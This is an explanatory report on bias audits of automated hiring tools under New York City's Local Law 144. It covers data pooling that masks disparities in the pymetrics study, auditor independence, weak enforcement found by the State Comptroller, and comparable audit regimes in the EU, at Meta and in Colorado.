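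Historical data can also come from other employers, because the law lets an auditor pool records from several of them. Reports posted by JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the clothing retailer Burlington seemed to share some results for tools from the same vendor, HireVue. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't establish why, but pooling is a plausible explanation. A person who applied to JetBlue could read its audit without learning how the tool treated JetBlue's own applicants.

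The best evidence of what pooling can hide comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study that no law required. It used records of 4.2 million job applications from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 1,746 jobs at 156 employers. The records came from pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

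The researchers first pooled all the jobs, then tested each job separately. They counted a job as having an adverse impact if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after they corrected for testing many jobs.

| Group | Recommended, all jobs pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Jobs tested separately | Jobs with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
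| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

The pooled ratios easily pass the four-fifths rule, but about one in ten of the jobs tested had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These jobs received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling hid the differences between jobs, as in the earlier example of the warehouse and the office. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected jobs at the same rate as the most favoured group.

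The finding is striking because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had checked seven models and confirmed that the company constrained each one during training to avoid adverse impact. A model can satisfy that constraint on its training data and still produce a large gap between groups of applicants.

The study has some of the same gaps as the New York audits. Race was missing for 60% of applicants, and employers could use the recommendations in different ways. Testing jobs separately also leaves fewer people in each test, so the researchers could assess fewer than half of the jobs for Black applicants. But American guidelines on discrimination apply to one job at a time, and New York could require auditors to test jobs that way wherever there are enough applicants.

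The study also found that 4% of the people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict if the decisions were independent. No version of the city's audit would have revealed this, because neither an employer nor its auditor can see the pattern in that employer's own records.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about New York's audits in the second half of 2023 and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. This is partly because the law makes employers responsible for the audit, while the vendor that built the tool usually holds the model and much of the data. New York put the duty on employers mainly because a city has little authority over software companies based elsewhere.

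Courts may apply discrimination law to vendors that the city's law doesn't cover. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker who says employers rejected him for more than 100 positions is suing the company whose software they used. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it screens applicants for its customers. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, stresses that the employers still face legal liability too.

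The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The law excludes anyone with a financial stake in the employer or the tool's vendor, but it lets the employer pick and pay the auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose next year's contract. Because the law requires only a report, auditors who want to help clients reduce bias have to sell that help separately, which gives them another reason to keep the client happy.

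An experiment on pollution audits suggests that these incentives matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone would recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a bias audit whose underlying data nobody else can see.

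Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a system look trustworthy without properly examining it. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples. One report based entirely on test data showed its results as green, yellow or red lights, and every light was green. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it gave a failing result.

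The charge doesn't fit all the audits, though. More than half contain a ratio below 0.8, so auditors often publish figures that could embarrass a client. The bigger danger is probably that auditors can favour the client through choices they make before the calculation, such as which employers' records to pool, which years to include and which cut-off to use. They can do this without falsifying a number, and the public summary often gives readers too little detail to notice.

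An auditor can work with a company and remain independent. Bommasani and colleagues relied on pymetrics for their data, but their agreement gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. Few paid auditors can expect such terms unless a law requires them.

### One problem or seventeen

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. She also said that it hadn't received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

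The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

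A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants rarely have grounds for a complaint. They may not know that an employer used a tool or whether the law covers it.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17, and nobody has ruled on them. Even so, a few borderline cases can't explain the difference. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

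The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Employers that had published nothing could not appear in the review, so the companies that had made some effort to comply got the most scrutiny.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. (They write for DCI Consulting Group,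 which conducts these audits and produced all the duplicated results that Gerchick and colleagues identified.)

Sources disagree about how much of this is the law's fault. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempted it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could improve enforcement considerably without changing the law.

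The city has more capacity to do so in 2026. A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over in January after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His first initiatives dealt with hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

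New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also calls for a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in employment decisions, affect employees. None of these steps prevents employers from deciding that their own tools aren't covered.

### Platform audits in Europe

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act avoids several of New York's mistakes. The European Commission decides which platforms must have an audit, so a company can't exempt itself. The auditor must reach a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommend changes unless the verdict is positive. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will follow the recommendations, or to explain why it won't. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators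 get the full text.

The rules on independence are also stricter. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audit for a year before or after it, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The fee may not depend on the result. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to keep the client.

Platforms published the first of these audits in November 2024. They are hard to compare with New York's because their auditors don't have to measure outcomes for any group. A platform can therefore receive a "positive" verdict on its risk assessment even if it shows men and women different job advertisements.

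The audits also had little to do with the first penalty under the Act, the €120 million fine that X received in December 2025. The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before any platform had published an audit. This suggests that a regulator with its own staff and powers can find violations without waiting for an audit, though it doesn't establish that the auditors missed anything.

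### A settlement with a pass mark

Meta's 2022 settlement over housing advertisements set numerical targets, which neither New York nor Article 37 does. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the variance between the actual and eligible audiences to 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race.

The outside experiments described earlier are some of the best available evidence that such targets change what a company does, at least on the measure they cover. Meta's system changed the audience of the same hair-product advertisement much more under a housing label, where Meta had targets to meet, than under a job or credit label, where it had none.

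The settlement also shows the risk of a narrow target, since Meta could meet the target while showing an advertisement to fewer people overall. A minimum impact ratio in New York could have a similar flaw, because an employer could raise its ratio by shortlisting fewer men rather than more women.

Colorado's rules for insurers do not require an independent auditor, as Groves and colleagues note. Since November 2023, life insurers have had to manage the risk that their algorithms and outside data discriminate unfairly, and report to the state on how they do so. In September 2023, the state's insurance division proposed a specific test. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, and investigate further if approval rates differed between racial groups by five percentage points or more. Unlike New York's rules, the proposal set a threshold, but insurers would have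 tested themselves, and the results would have depended on guesses about race.

### What a better law could fix

Many of New York's problems have little to do with impact ratios. The city could decide which tools the law covers, ban randomly generated scores, and require separate results for each employer and job. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish it on a central website and keep the old versions. Reports would use a standard, machine-readable format and include the tool's version number and the dates of the data.

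Even the best law would leave other problems. Applicants can decline to state their race, although a law could require auditors to report how much the missing answers might change the result. In a single job, some groups will have too few applicants to test. Auditors also can't identify the cause of a low ratio from the ratio alone, so even an honest auditor with complete records may be unable to tell an employer what to change.

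There is still a good case for a weak audit duty, because it creates records that other people can check. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random scores and duplicated results only because employers had published their reports, and the researchers have released the combined data for others to use. The Comptroller's staff likewise found the 17 potential violations among companies with published audits.

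That benefit shrinks if publishing an audit attracts more scrutiny than publishing nothing. New York could reduce this problem by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement naming the tool. Employers claiming an exemption would also have to explain how much weight they give the tool's output. The department could then check a sample of those claims, including some from employers that have never published an audit.
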